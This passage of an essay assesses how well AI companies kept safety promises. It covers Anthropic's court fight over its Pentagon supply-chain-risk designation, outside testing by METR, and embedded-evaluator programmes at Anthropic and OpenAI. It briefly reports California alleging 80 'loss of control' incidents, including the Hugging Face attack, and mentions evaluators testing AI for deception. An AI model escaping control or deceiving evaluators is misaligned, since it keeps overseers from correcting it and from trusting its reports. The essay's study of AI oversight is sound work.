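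Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a copy of an ABC News report. Her reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the term, which suggests hidden tampering, whereas Anthropic had told its customer exactly what it wouldn't do.

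The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it on 13 October, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

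#### How much the refusal achieved

Anthropic kept its promise at a real cost, which makes this the best costly signal any AI company has sent about limits on the use of its models. But the refusal didn't limit the Pentagon much, because it lost one supplier and still had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. By February, those three were supplying a new internal military network and Anthropic wasn't, according to Fortune.

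If Anthropic had held a decisive advantage, the government would have had no such alternative. Officials would have had a much stronger reason to carry out their threat of compulsion, and Anthropic would have had more power to resist. Successful compulsion would give a government unrestricted use of the system, and successful resistance would let a company overrule an elected government, so neither outcome is obviously good.

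The ruling also bears on Patell and Guest's idea of training AI to refuse orders that violate other countries' sovereignty. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may treat a supplier's built-in refusals as grounds for excluding it. A developer that wanted such limits would have to give up military business or persuade the government to ask for them.

### Outside testing before release

Companies have largely kept some promises. In 2023 they told the White House that they would let outsiders test their models, and the leading developers have mostly done so. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists at least 12 evaluations it carried out with companies between March 2023 and September 2026. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given several outside testers early versions of its o3 model and had worked with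 the American and British AI safety institutes.

In early 2026, some companies went further and showed METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

This promise was fairly easy to keep. Outside testers help a company find faults before its customers do, and METR takes no payment for the work. METR had also published results on GPT-4 and Claude four months before the White House commitments, so some companies had promised to continue what they were already doing. METR's reports on some models, such as GPT-4o, came out months after the models were released. Its list is therefore better evidence that companies gave access than that anyone finished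 testing before release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei made a more demanding promise, to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who test only a finished model can't see what went wrong during its development. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier.

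Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was unconvincing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic picked Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with the company. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

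On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR, an outside evaluator, employee-like access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). The team has company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but it can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

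OpenAI's programme began a month later and is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with set limits on what the team can see. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

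Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

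Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI linked it to the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The Accord calls only for independent outside assessment, so OpenAI may be quietly replacing Altman's pledge with a weaker promise.

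In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees who fear dismissal will probably be less frank with evaluators, even when the rules allow them to talk.

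OpenAI also had a legal reason to show progress. California sued the company the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Both programmes are too new to judge. A better test will come when an evaluator finds something embarrassing about a model the company wants to release, and readers can see how much of the finding remains after the redactions.

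### Which promises lasted

| Promise | How precise | Deadline | Who outside could check | Cost of keeping it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing, several companies, 2023 | Partly | None | The testers | Low | Mostly kept |
| 20% of compute for superalignment, OpenAI, 2023 | A number, but ambiguous | July 2027 | Nobody | High | Apparently not kept |
| No AI for weapons or abusive surveillance, Google, 2018 | Fairly | None | Nobody with full access | Rose with military demand | Withdrawn after six years |
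| Pause without adequate safeguards, Anthropic, 2023 | Partly | None | Nobody with power to enforce it | Potentially very high | Withdrawn |
| Two excluded military uses, Anthropic | Yes | None | The Pentagon | High | Kept |
| Employee-like access, Anthropic, 2026 | Partly | None | METR | Moderate | Largely kept so far |
| Employee-like access, OpenAI, 2026 | Partly | None | Four assessors | Moderate | Partly kept so far |

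Seven promises are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't a random sample, because they were included for having made news. A broken promise usually makes more news than a kept one. The same few companies also made most of the seven.

With that caution, whether outsiders could check a promise seems to have mattered more than how precise it was. OpenAI's 20% promise was the only one with both a number and a deadline, but nobody outside the company could see how it divided up its chips. In the three cases where companies have mostly kept their word so far, outsiders could tell whether they had been given access. Low cost probably helped too, but it can't explain why Anthropic gave up so much Pentagon business. Anthropic's two exceptions were easy to understand, and because the Pentagon's ultimatum was public, dropping them would have embarrassed the company in front of its staff and customers.

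Google and Anthropic both withdrew their pledges openly and gave competition as a reason. The holder of a decisive advantage would lose that excuse, because no competitor could overtake it if it paused or turned down weapons work. But it would also have less to fear from breaking its word. These cases can't show which effect would matter more, since every company involved could still lose business to the others.
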